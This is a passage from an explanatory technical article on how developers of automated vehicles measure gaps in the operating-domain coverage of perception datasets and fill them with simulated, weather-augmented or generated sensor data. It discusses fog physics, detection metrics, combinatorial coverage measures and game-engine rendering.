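# Simulated and synthetic data for filling operating-domain coverage gaps in perception datasets

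## Operating domains, perception datasets and the conditions they lack

Synthetic sensor data are camera images, laser scans or radar returns produced wholly or partly by computer. Developers of automated vehicles use them to supply conditions that their road recordings lack, such as dense fog, rain at night or an unusual object in the lane. Aviation engineers face the same shortage, but most of the published evidence comes from road vehicles.

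### The operating domain and the perception system

A vehicle's perception system is the software that identifies objects, lanes and free space from the output of its cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). Much of the research on synthetic data concerns the system's object detector, which draws a box around each pedestrian, car or cyclist and assigns it a class and a confidence score.

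No automated vehicle on sale works everywhere, so makers state an operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain, for each one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines an ODD as the operating conditions a system is designed for, including limits of environment, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle simulation and testing, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle that follows set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system confined to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. An ISO standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets requirements for the hierarchy of conditions that developers use to define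 an ODD.

A narrow operating domain needs less data. The motorway system's maker has excluded rain from the domain and can do without most rainy recordings, although the vehicle must still detect rain when it starts. The data must cover every condition that remains in the domain, however rare. The Commission's regulation includes heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras among the critical scenarios for assessing a system.

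Developers build a detector from a dataset of recordings in which people have marked the objects. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of the dataset into three parts. The detector learns from a training set, developers often use a validation set to choose between versions and settings, and they measure performance across the operating domain on a test set of recordings not used in either step. A coverage gap is a condition inside the domain, or a combination of conditions, with too few examples in the dataset. Combinations cause most of the problems. For example, a dataset may have many recordings of fog, of night and of pedestrians, but almost none of pedestrians in fog at night.

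### Why rare conditions stay rare in recordings

Fog is a convenient case because meteorologists can put a number on it. The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength. In uniform fog, the fraction of light that survives a path of d metres is exp(−βd), where β expresses the thickness of the fog, so

MOR = −ln(0.05)/β ≈ 3/β.

In fog with an attenuation coefficient of β = 0.06 per metre, the meteorological optical range (MOR) is 50 m. A camera 25 m from a pedestrian in that fog receives about 22% of the light the pedestrian reflects towards it, and at 100 m it receives 0.25%. Lidar loses more because its pulse crosses the fog twice, which leaves 5% for a target only 25 m away. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) notes that fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km.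 This definition covers an enormous range of visibility, so two datasets with "fog" in their descriptions may have little in common.

Dense fog is rare. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, cite a figure of 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Even in foggy regions, visibility falls below 50 m at most 15 times a year. To record bad weather, the team drove a car fitted with sensors 10,000 km through northern Europe in February and December 2019, collecting about 1.4 million frames. Only 10,060 of them showed dense fog, defined as visibility under 100 m, which is about 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Snow appeared in 375,000.

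A large fleet does not remove the imbalance. Waymo has driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, but its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow, at most a thousandth as many.

Foggy frames also contain fewer objects to learn from because, as Mohamed and Huang point out, fewer vehicles and pedestrians go out in fog. The counts in the supplement by Bijelic and colleagues are consistent with this, with roughly 0.7 labelled pedestrians per dense-fog frame, compared with about 3 per frame over the whole labelled set. Part of the difference must come from fog hiding people from the annotators, and part from where the fog occurred.

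Danger also limits what can be recorded. Nobody can responsibly ask a volunteer to step in front of a moving car on a public road in 40 m visibility, so a recording campaign avoids the encounters that a safety engineer most wants to see. Waymo runs its extreme cases, such as loss of traction on ice, on closed courses.

Labelling sensor data takes more work in bad weather than in good. Bijelic and colleagues discarded 44.66% of the frames in their initial sample before annotation because the scene barely changed, no object appeared, or a sensor had failed or was covered by snow and dirt. The remaining frames were still skewed towards good weather, so they added another 6,444 frames of adverse conditions from the recordings. Annotators drew 3D boxes in the combined lidar and radar points, corrected them against the camera image and added 2D boxes for objects they had missed. Fog interferes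 with 3D labelling because few laser pulses return from anything beyond it, so the team drew only 2D boxes for recordings from a fog chamber.

The Seeing Through Fog dataset remains a standard source of real fog, but its dense-fog images contain only 47 labelled cyclists and 700 of its 36,382 labelled pedestrians. For their 2026 study, Mohamed and Huang assembled a foggy subset of 1,140 images with 3,362 labelled objects. They split it about 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, which left about 170 test images. Their clear-weather training set, from Waymo's public dataset, had 270,000 images.

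Those counts also don't separate day from night. About 32% of the labelled frames in Seeing Through Fog were recorded at night. If the same share holds in dense fog, around 225 of the 700 pedestrians appear in dense fog at night. This is only an estimate, since the frequency of fog varies with the time of day, but it indicates the scale of the gap for one class of object under one pair of conditions.

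### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, a program compares its boxes with the human labels. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian, and the detector draws one of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common rule counts a box as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5. Some benchmarks require 0.7 for cars, and others average the score over several thresholds, so two scores are comparable only under the same rule.

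Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a test has four labelled pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes, three of which match, precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

Both numbers depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by working down the list of boxes from the most confident to the least:

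| Box, most confident first | Match? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each match raises recall by 0.25. AP is the sum of the precision at each match, weighted by that rise in recall: 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. The fourth pedestrian adds nothing because the detector never found them. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. If AP were 0.80 for vehicles, 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.40 for cyclists, mAP would be 0.63.

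A score over a whole test set can hide a total failure in a rare condition. In Seeing Through Fog, 1.9% of the pedestrians appear in dense fog. A detector with a recall of zero in dense fog and 0.90 everywhere else would still reach 0.88 overall, and a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance. Developers can see the failure only if they score the dense-fog frames separately, which requires having enough of those frames.

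### One missing scene, four ways to obtain it

Suppose the missing scene is a pedestrian crossing the road in fog at night. For rendered data, a developer places the pedestrian in a 3D model of a street, turns off the sun and adds fog, and a game engine or sensor simulator computes what the camera would record. For weather-augmented data, the developer takes a real recording of a pedestrian on a clear night, and a physical model dims every pixel according to its distance and adds the light that fog would scatter into the lens. For generated data, a model trained on many real images or videos produces the scene, typically from a text description, a sketch of the layout or an existing recording. The remaining option is to stage the scene in a test chamber, where nozzles fill the air with real droplets while a person or a dummy walks in front of real sensors.

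"Synthetic data" covers rendered, weather-augmented and generated data. It excludes chamber recordings because, although the fog in them is artificial, none of the data is computed.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset rendered with the driving simulator CARLA that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. They also cite NVIDIA's Cosmos as an example of a generative model. Mohamed and Huang added computed fog to clear images, but only daytime ones, so their dataset would not supply foggy night scenes. Bijelic and colleagues came closer by staging a pedestrian crossing the road in a fog chamber at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 m, with the ambient light off in some recordings. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* also lists a fog-chamber benchmark with day and night scenes at 17 visibility levels, from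 20 to 100 m in steps of 5 m.

The methods differ in how their images are labelled. A simulator stores the pedestrian's position, so it can output an exact box automatically. A weather-augmented image keeps the boxes that annotators drew on the clear original, which is how Mohamed and Huang obtained 270,000 labelled foggy images without drawing new boxes. With a generative model, the developer has to either specify the pedestrian's position and rely on the output to match it, or label the output afterwards. Chamber recordings need human annotators, just as road recordings do.

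### Training on such data and testing on them

A developer can add an artificial scene to the training set to try to improve the detector, or to the test set to measure how well the detector performs. A scene used for testing has to meet a higher standard.

Mohamed and Huang found that established methods of simulating fog from lidar distances can leave distant objects too clear, because the scanner's range is limited and everything beyond it can stay free of fog. A detector trained on such images learns too little about faint, distant pedestrians, though a test on real fog will reveal this weakness. Flawed training data can even make a detector worse than it would have been without them. Mohamed and Huang measured this effect on real foggy images after training with their own synthetic fog under standard settings.

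If the test set includes the same images, the error makes the test results wrong too. The detector finds pedestrians whom real fog would have hidden, so recall goes up, and the mistake can't be seen from the result alone. Errors can also lower recall. When a program adds fog with an MOR of 50 m, a pedestrian 150 m away keeps her bounding box, although only about one part in 8,000 of her light would reach the camera. The test then counts a miss that no camera could have avoided. A difference between synthetic and real data that changes how a detector learns or performs is called the domain gap, and it directly affects test results.

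Developers can reserve real fog recordings for testing, but there are too few for a precise test. Bijelic and colleagues took this approach, training their main system on clear weather alone and testing it on the adverse frames. If 15% of the estimated 225 pedestrians in fog at night went into a test set, it would hold about 34. A detector that found 30 of them would have a recall of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.73 to 0.95, even if the 34 were independent draws. It might miss one such pedestrian in twenty, or more than one in four. Developers therefore want synthetic test data most in the conditions where they have the fewest real recordings to check it against.

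Regulators have attached conditions to this use. The European Commission's regulation sets out criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved global rules for automated driving that require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The accompanying UN Regulation has not yet taken effect. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

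## Measuring how much of the operating domain a dataset covers

Before making artificial scenes, an engineer needs to know which scenes the dataset lacks. The usual method, borrowed from software testing, is to describe the operating domain as a set of parameters such as weather, light and road type, divide each parameter into a few values, tag every scene in the dataset with its values, and list the combinations that never appear. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) describes a version for cars and unmanned aircraft in which the engineer also removes surplus recordings. Rabe has not yet tried it on public driving datasets.

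### Listing the parameters

Only conditions on the list can be counted, so every later step depends on it. As a starting point, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, suggest that developers who define their domain under ISO 34503 take the matching tags from its companion standard, ISO 34504. Other teams begin with an ontology, a structured description of the things around a vehicle and how they relate to one another. *Autonomous Systems* (2026), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises work by Li, Tao and Wotawa in which software converts an ontology into test cases. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) adds the sensors to the description of a dataset, since a detector trained on recordings from passenger cars may do worse with the view from another kind of vehicle.

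Lists of this sort describe the road but help less with what can go wrong in an image, such as glare, blur or a transparent object. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger built a checklist of such problems, CV-HAZOP, by adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to find out how a plant might go wrong. The team followed light through five places: the light source, the medium it crosses, the objects it strikes, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. Each place has parameters, such as an object's texture, position and reflectance. The experts applied short guide words to each parameter to prompt ideas about how it might deviate. Applying "less" to the transparency of the medium, for example, suggests fog. Nine experts worked on the checklist for a year and produced more than 900 entries.

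Nobody could use all 900 as parameters in one count, so an engineer still has to choose which to include. The engineer is just as free to choose the values within each parameter. For example, "fog" could be one value or five.

### A worked count

Suppose an engineer settles on six parameters for an object detector:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, snow, light fog, dense fog | 5 |
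| Light | day, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Road | motorway, rural road, city street, junction | 4 |
| Object | car, lorry, motorcycle, cyclist, pedestrian, animal | 6 |
| Distance to object | under 25 m, 25–75 m, over 75 m | 3 |
| Road surface | dry, wet, icy | 3 |

There are 5 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 full combinations, and a realistic list would have many more parameters. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that the dataset include every combination of values for any t parameters. With t = 2, the dataset must include each weather with each light, each weather with each object, and so on through all 15 pairs of parameters, for a total of 257 pairs of values. With t = 3, there are 1,391 triples.

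Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the dataset at least once and Uₜ is the set of all the valid ones. A dataset that contains 206 of the 257 pairs has a 2-way coverage of 80%. The 51 others, each with a name such as "snow, motorcycle", are the engineer's shopping list.

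Each scene has one value for each parameter, so it covers 15 pairs. Weather and object alone have 5 × 6 = 30 pairs, and a scene can cover only one of them, so full pairwise coverage needs at least 30 scenes. Full coverage of triples needs at least 5 × 4 × 6 = 120. The method is attractive because these numbers are small next to 4,320, but a dataset with full pairwise coverage can still miss triples. For example, it can contain pedestrians in dense fog, pedestrians at night and dense fog at night, but no pedestrian in dense fog at night.

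The total must exclude impossible combinations, or the dataset can never reach 100% coverage. If the engineer rules out rain on a dry road, this removes one pair, 17 triples and 288 full combinations. Exclusions need care because they can remove conditions that do occur. For example, the road is still mostly dry in the first minute of a shower, and a car may well meet a cyclist then.

### Growing a dataset by its missing pairs

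Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues tried the procedure at Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). Their example was a child crossing the road at a junction, described by ten parameters with 11,520 combinations. They excluded wet or icy roads without reflections, which left 9,216 combinations and 321 pairs of parameter values. PICT, an open-source tool, generated 21 scenes that together contain every pair and 73 that together contain every triple.

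The team's eight existing simulated scenes covered 175 of the pairs, or 54.5%. Starting from those scenes, PICT generated 15 more to cover the rest. The team also drew scenes at random to approximate unplanned driving. A set of 21 random scenes missed about 28 pairs, and a set of 50 missed about three. It took around 100 to cover nearly all of them. Real driving would presumably cover fewer pairs with the same number of scenes, since fog is much rarer in real weather than in random draws from a table.

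In a larger model of road layouts, 420 scenes contained all 6,604 pairs of values for 15 parameters. The team then added road friction, with four levels, to represent a parameter overlooked at first. If every earlier scene had normal friction, PICT had to add 63 scenes to cover the new pairs. If friction had varied at random in the earlier scenes, it usually had to add none. Developers who generate scenes can guard against such omissions with little effort by also varying settings that aren't on their parameter list.

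Gladisch and colleagues also measured two public datasets of street images. Neither dataset had detailed tags for conditions, so the researchers used the labelled object classes instead, recording whether each was present in an image. For Cityscapes, 34 classes gave 2,244 pairs. The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8% of these pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. For the larger A2D2 dataset, 10,557 images covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs.

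Three labels that never vary account for 195 of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the Cityscapes training images, so most of the shortfall has little to do with streets. "Ego vehicle" and "out of region of interest" are present in every image, and "license plate" is present in none. Without these labels, coverage would be about 98%. Three-quarters of all pairs include the absence of at least one class, which is easy to find in a street scene. The percentages show that the count works on thousands of images, but they don't measure coverage of rain, fog or darkness.

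The coverage score also depends on how combinations are counted. A2D2's 96.4% is the share of value pairs present. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* (Simos, Kleine and colleagues) uses a stricter measure, the share of parameter combinations for which every value combination is present. A2D2 has every value combination for 602 of its 703 pairs of classes, so it scores 85.6% on that measure.

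### Comparing a training set with its destination

Full coverage of a table is often more than a developer needs. A shuttle company moving to a new town wants to know what the town contains that its training set lacks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this, set-difference combinatorial coverage. For a target dataset T and a training set S it is

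|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

the share of the target's t-way combinations that are missing from the training set. Zero means the training set has them all. Despite its name, a higher value means worse coverage.

Suppose the company's training set contains 180 of the 257 pairs in the table above, and a week of recordings from a foggy port contains 90, of which 27 are not in the training set. The measure is 27/90 = 0.30, and those 27 pairs are the ones to collect or synthesise. In the opposite direction, the measure is 117/180 = 0.65, because 117 of the training set's pairs never appeared in the port recordings. The two values measure different things, so a developer has to state which direction a figure refers to.

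The standard example uses satellite images of aircraft. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, describes two sets of images, one of 21,151 and one of 10,849. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, while a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the set-difference measure could have predicted this. The example is a good argument against judging a dataset by its size, but it is weak evidence for the measure because it is a single pair of datasets, explained only after the results were known.

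### Bins, weights and counts above one

Combinatorial coverage needs a finite number of values, so an engineer has to divide continuous quantities into bins. One bin might cover fog with a visibility (MOR) of 50 to 200 m. A single image taken anywhere in that range fills the bin, even though a camera receives nearly 90 times as much light from a pedestrian 100 m away when visibility is 200 m as when it is 50 m. Narrower bins help but require more scenes. Splitting "dense fog" into three values raises the example's total from 257 pairs to 297 and the minimum number of scenes from 30 to 42.

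Unweighted coverage also counts all combinations equally. An engineer can weight each condition by how often drivers meet it, but this hides gaps in rare conditions. Bijelic and colleagues put dense fog at 0.01% of typical driving, so a dataset that lacks only dense fog would have a weighted coverage of 99.99%. Its unweighted pairwise coverage in the example would be 92%, because 20 pairs involve dense fog. Frequency weighting is suitable for estimating average performance, but to find gaps that could lead to injury, the weights would also have to include the severity of a failure.

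A single scene is also a low bar. De Gelder and colleagues count up to a chosen number n. They sort recordings into scenario categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and tag each scenario. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

with the sum running over every tag and category. A cell with 12 scenarios counts as full for n = 10 and contributes 0.12 of a cell for n = 100.

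They tested this on HighD, a set of vehicle tracks from drone footage of German motorways that covers more than 40,000 km of driving. With ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% at n = 10 and lower at n = 100. The cell with the fewest scenarios, in which the car changes lane while another vehicle moves right, had 12. The tags describe only vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, so 100% coverage does not show that the dataset includes a range of weather or light conditions.

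De Gelder and colleagues partly address unlisted situations by measuring how much of the recorded time belongs to at least one scenario. In HighD it was about 75%, and the rest was mostly driving that fitted none of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" raised the figure to 100%. The same check can be applied to the road users near the car, to find those who never take part in a scenario. It can find things that are in the recordings but missing from the list, but not conditions missing from both.

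### Coverage without a list of conditions

Some researchers avoid the list by using a neural network to describe the images. The network turns each image into a string of numbers that gives its position in an embedding space, or latent space, where similar images tend to lie close together. *Test-Time Coverage* (2026) counts the training images that lie within a given distance of their nearest image from the place of use. For two target cities, its method for choosing training data picked more than three times as much data from one city and twice as much from the other as competing methods did.

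In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) apply t-way coverage to latent numbers. They train a generative model that compresses each image to a few numbers and can generate an image from such numbers. They divide each number's range into 20 equally probable intervals and generate images until every feasible combination of intervals for any three numbers has appeared. One of their five datasets consists of runway pictures taken from an aircraft, each compressed to eight numbers. Their program needed 13,504 images to cover all the three-way combinations in the central 99% of the latent space, while random sampling needed about 96,000.

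Measuring coverage in a model's learned latent space requires no manual tagging and picks up variation that no expert thought of. However, the dimensions of the space have no descriptive labels. A recording crew cannot use an empty cell described as "interval 4 of dimension 2 with interval 17 of dimension 6", although a generative model can try to produce an image for it. The space is also learned from existing images, so if they include no fog, it is unlikely to have a region for fog, and full coverage of it will not reveal the gap.

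### Tagging ninety thousand scenes

Measuring coverage of named conditions requires tagging the data, which is slow to do by hand. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) set out to identify which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path, appeared in each of 90,000 scenes from Nuro, a delivery-robot and self-driving company. Each scene lasts 5 to 15 seconds but takes a person 10 to 15 minutes to tag, so tagging the whole set by hand would take at least 15,000 hours.

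A largely automated tool designed by experts first tagged 10,000 scenes. The team used 8,000 of those to adapt a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, and that model tagged the other 80,000 scenes at about 69 seconds each. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network that takes about 7 seconds per scene, to reproduce the vision-language model's tags from numbers that the car's own software had already computed.

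On 2,000 held-back scenes, the larger model reached an F1 score of 0.84 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) and SCOUT reached 0.80. The larger model got every tag right in 76.2% of scenes. That is good enough for many purposes, but errors distort the counts of rare conditions most. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 10 of the 90,000 scenes, and the tagger finds eight of them but also wrongly applies the tag to one scene in a thousand. The cell will appear to hold about 98 scenes, 90 of them mistakes. If the condition never occurred, the cell would still appear to hold 90. Engineers who rely on automatic tags should therefore check the scenes in thinly filled cells by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them.

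### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in data

An empty cell is a reason to collect or make scenes, but a poor score in a cell may have another cause, which more data may not fix. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaps caused by insufficient knowledge of the operating domain from gaps inherent in the data. If a developer never considered cyclists in snow, the gap is of the first kind, and new scenes can close it. More recordings of the same kind will not help when sensor noise or ambiguity hides the correct answer, for example when almost no light from a pedestrian reaches the camera through dense fog.

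To decide which cells need work, Moustafa and colleagues set a performance target τ and require that, in each condition o, the detector meets it with high probability:

P(performance ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the target is a recall of 0.90 with α = 0.05. If a detector finds 30 of 34 pedestrians in fog at night, as in the earlier example, the developer has a data gap, meaning too few examples to judge the detector. If the test set has 2,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 1,400, recall is 0.70 ± 0.02 and the detector has failed, which Moustafa and colleagues call a confirmed performance gap. Both cases fail the requirement, but only the second is known to need a better detector.

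They also divide data gaps by level. A dataset may have no foggy nights, foggy nights without cyclists, or foggy nights on which every cyclist rides down the same street in the same jacket. A table of weather and light would show only the missing foggy nights. Adding object class would also show the missing cyclists, but the cell for cyclists on foggy nights would still count as filled even if every example had the same street and jacket.

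The proposal calculates the detector's overall expected loss by multiplying the expected loss in each condition by the probability of that condition and adding the results. According to the proposal, small errors in rare conditions can raise this total considerably. That is true only if the loss is enormous, because a condition with a probability of 0.0001 otherwise adds almost nothing. The separate requirement for each condition is more useful than the total. The proposal is still a concept and includes no experiments.

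### Full cells, poor data

Recordings commonly contain many nearly identical frames. A car that waits ten seconds in fog while one pedestrian crosses will record 100 frames at ten frames a second. A frame count would overstate how well the dataset covers pedestrians in fog, because all 100 frames show the same encounter. Counting separate drives or locations is a simple correction. Another is to measure distances between the images in an embedding space, which would also reveal when a simulator reuses a handful of pedestrian models.

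Synthetic data make high coverage very easy to reach. A developer can use PICT to list the few dozen scenes that complete the table, render them all and report 100% pairwise coverage the same day. Nuro already fills gaps with synthetic scenes, and *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one that the company generated from a written description. A developer can also write each missing cell as a program in a scene language such as Scenic. But a cell counts as full even if its simulated fog looks unrealistic, so coverage from real and synthetic scenes should be reported in separate columns.

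Synthetic datasets also have gaps wherever nobody specified the variety. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents each scene as a graph of vehicles and their relations, and compares scenes from the simulator CARLA with real ones from the Argoverse dataset. A pattern in which one of four vehicles at an intersection pulls out of its lane appears in 8.2% of the real scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones. One car following another is more common in simulation, appearing in 42.3% of scenes compared with 31.8% of the real ones.

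### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The case for small values of t comes from ordinary software, where NIST reports that all or nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer, and often just one or two. Whether perception systems fail in the same way is less clear. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode failed to deal with a white lorry against a bright sky. It counts four factors: the lorry's colour, the sky, the lorry's height and its angle to the car. A test set that covered every pair and every triple of factor values could still have left out that combination of four.

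NIST cites two encouraging studies of driving functions. Klück and colleagues (2023) found every type of fault on their list with 3-way combinatorial tests, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022) chose scenarios by interaction coverage and needed far fewer of them to catch the faults they had planted in driver-assistance software. Both studies tested how a system drives, using scenarios that came from models.

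The most direct evidence on images comes from handwritten digits. Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether its shape contained a closed loop, how dark it was, and its region in a latent space. Then they compared images that contained only pairs of factor values seen in training against images that had at least one new pair.

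| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no new pair | Accuracy, at least one new pair | Share of the target's pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At every angle the network did much worse on images with a new pair, so coverage is useful for picking out hard test cases. But it was a poor guide to overall accuracy, which fell sharply between 15° and 90° while the share of new pairs barely changed. The reverse set difference, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, did track accuracy. That correlation vanished when Cody and colleagues left out the latent-space factor, because the loop and darkness factors barely change when a digit turns. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics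 to Anticipate Classification* (2023) likewise notes that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset.

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But both findings can be true, because Li and colleagues looked at which parts of a network the test images activate, while Cody and colleagues looked at the properties of the images.

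Dola and colleagues looked for failures in rare images. Generated images have no correct labels, so they counted a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed. For digits, the fault rate was 5% in the central part of the latent space and 20% at its far edge. It rose from 13% to 17% for runway images and stayed at 6% for steering a simulated car. In most comparisons with an earlier generator, SINVAD, broader coverage also brought more faults. On common digit images, however, SINVAD found 842 faults to their 671, even though it covered only a fifth as much. They overtook SINVAD after generating a second batch.

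Missing cells are a better guide for testing than for training. When Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on rotated digits with new pairs, its accuracy did not improve, and mixing those images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from the whole region of latent space around them helped. If the same holds for detectors, a developer whose dataset has no pedestrians in dense fog at night should also add pedestrians in light fog and at dusk.

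## Rendering sensor data with game engines and reconstructed scenes

Most rendered data come from game engines, the software that draws the picture in a video game. Some newer simulators instead rebuild a recorded drive in 3D.

### From a 3D model to a camera image

To render a pedestrian crossing a wet street under a lamp, a developer needs a map of the street and a 3D model, or asset, for everything in view. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator of the same name, which runs on Unreal Engine 4. Its first version included models of 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, and two towns with a combined 4.3 km of road. The simulator randomized each pedestrian's outfit and each car's paint to add variety.

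Every surface also needs a material, which sets its colour and how it scatters light. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, while wet asphalt acts partly as a mirror and reflects a lamp as a long streak. The developer then sets the light from the sun, the sky and the lamps. CARLA's first version offered nine kinds of weather at both midday and sunset, but no night scenes.

Next, the engine calculates how much light reaches the camera from each surface. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method in games, deferred shading. The graphics card first stores the depth, orientation and reflectance of the surface visible at each pixel, then computes lighting only for those surfaces, which saves time. A wet road can reflect a lamp outside the frame, and games only approximate such reflections. Ray tracing renders them more accurately by following light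 from surface to surface, but it takes more computation.

So far this gives the light that would reach an ideal camera. A real lens bends straight lines and blurs the image, the exposure determines which areas turn pure white or black, and the sensor adds noise. Noise matters most in the dark. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose the pedestrian's coat sends 25 photons to a pixel and the wall behind her sends 20. The difference of 5 photons is about the same as the random variation in a single pixel. A simulator without noise would draw her as a faint but clean outline, which is much easier for a detector to find.

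### Reading labels from the scene

In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) generated labels automatically for their dataset, Virtual KITTI, by rendering each moment four times. One pass produced the image, another recorded the depth of each pixel, a third gave each object its own flat colour to mark its exact outline, and the last recorded how far each pixel had moved since the previous frame. A desktop computer rendered five to eight frames a second.

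Automatic labels can still be wrong for training. A 3D box projected into the image surrounds the whole pedestrian even if a parked van hides most of her. Gaidon and colleagues compared the area of each box with the number of pixels the object occupied, and ignored cars that were mostly hidden. In fog, they also calculated each car's visibility from the formula used to render the fog.

### Lidar and radar

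To simulate lidar, the program sends a ray into the 3D scene for each laser pulse and measures the distance to the first surface it hits. The strength of the return depends on the surface and falls with the square of the distance:

return strength ∝ ρ cos θ / R²,

where ρ is the surface's reflectivity, θ the angle at which the ray hits it and R the distance. A dark coat that reflects 10% of the light at 50 m gives the same return as a pale one that reflects 40% at 100 m. Real scanners record nothing if the return is too weak, or if a puddle or a car window sends the pulse off in another direction. A simulator that returns a point for every ray therefore produces scans that are too complete.

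Radar is harder to simulate because metal and smooth surfaces reflect its waves like mirrors. If a wave travels 30 m straight to a car but 34 m back by way of a guard rail, the radar reports a second object at 32 m. To reproduce this effect, called multipath, a simulator has to follow waves over several bounces. It also needs each object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects radar.

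### From computer games to CARLA

*Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He et al., 2023) lists FRIDA, from 2010, as the first public synthetic dataset for driving. Its 90 images show 18 road scenes, each in clear air and in four kinds of fog. The field grew quickly in 2016, when several groups began using game software.

Richter and colleagues labelled images from Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game whose code they could not see. They intercepted the commands the game sent to the graphics card and used them to find patches of pixels that shared the same 3D shape, texture and shading program. Once a person had labelled one patch, software copied the label to every matching patch in every image. The team labelled 25,000 images in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, while hand labelling in the same detail takes 60 to 90 minutes per image. A model trained on the game images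 and a third of CamVid, a small set of real street images, beat one trained on all of CamVid. SYNTHIA, released the same year, has more than 213,000 images of a virtual city built in the Unity game engine, across different seasons, weather and light.

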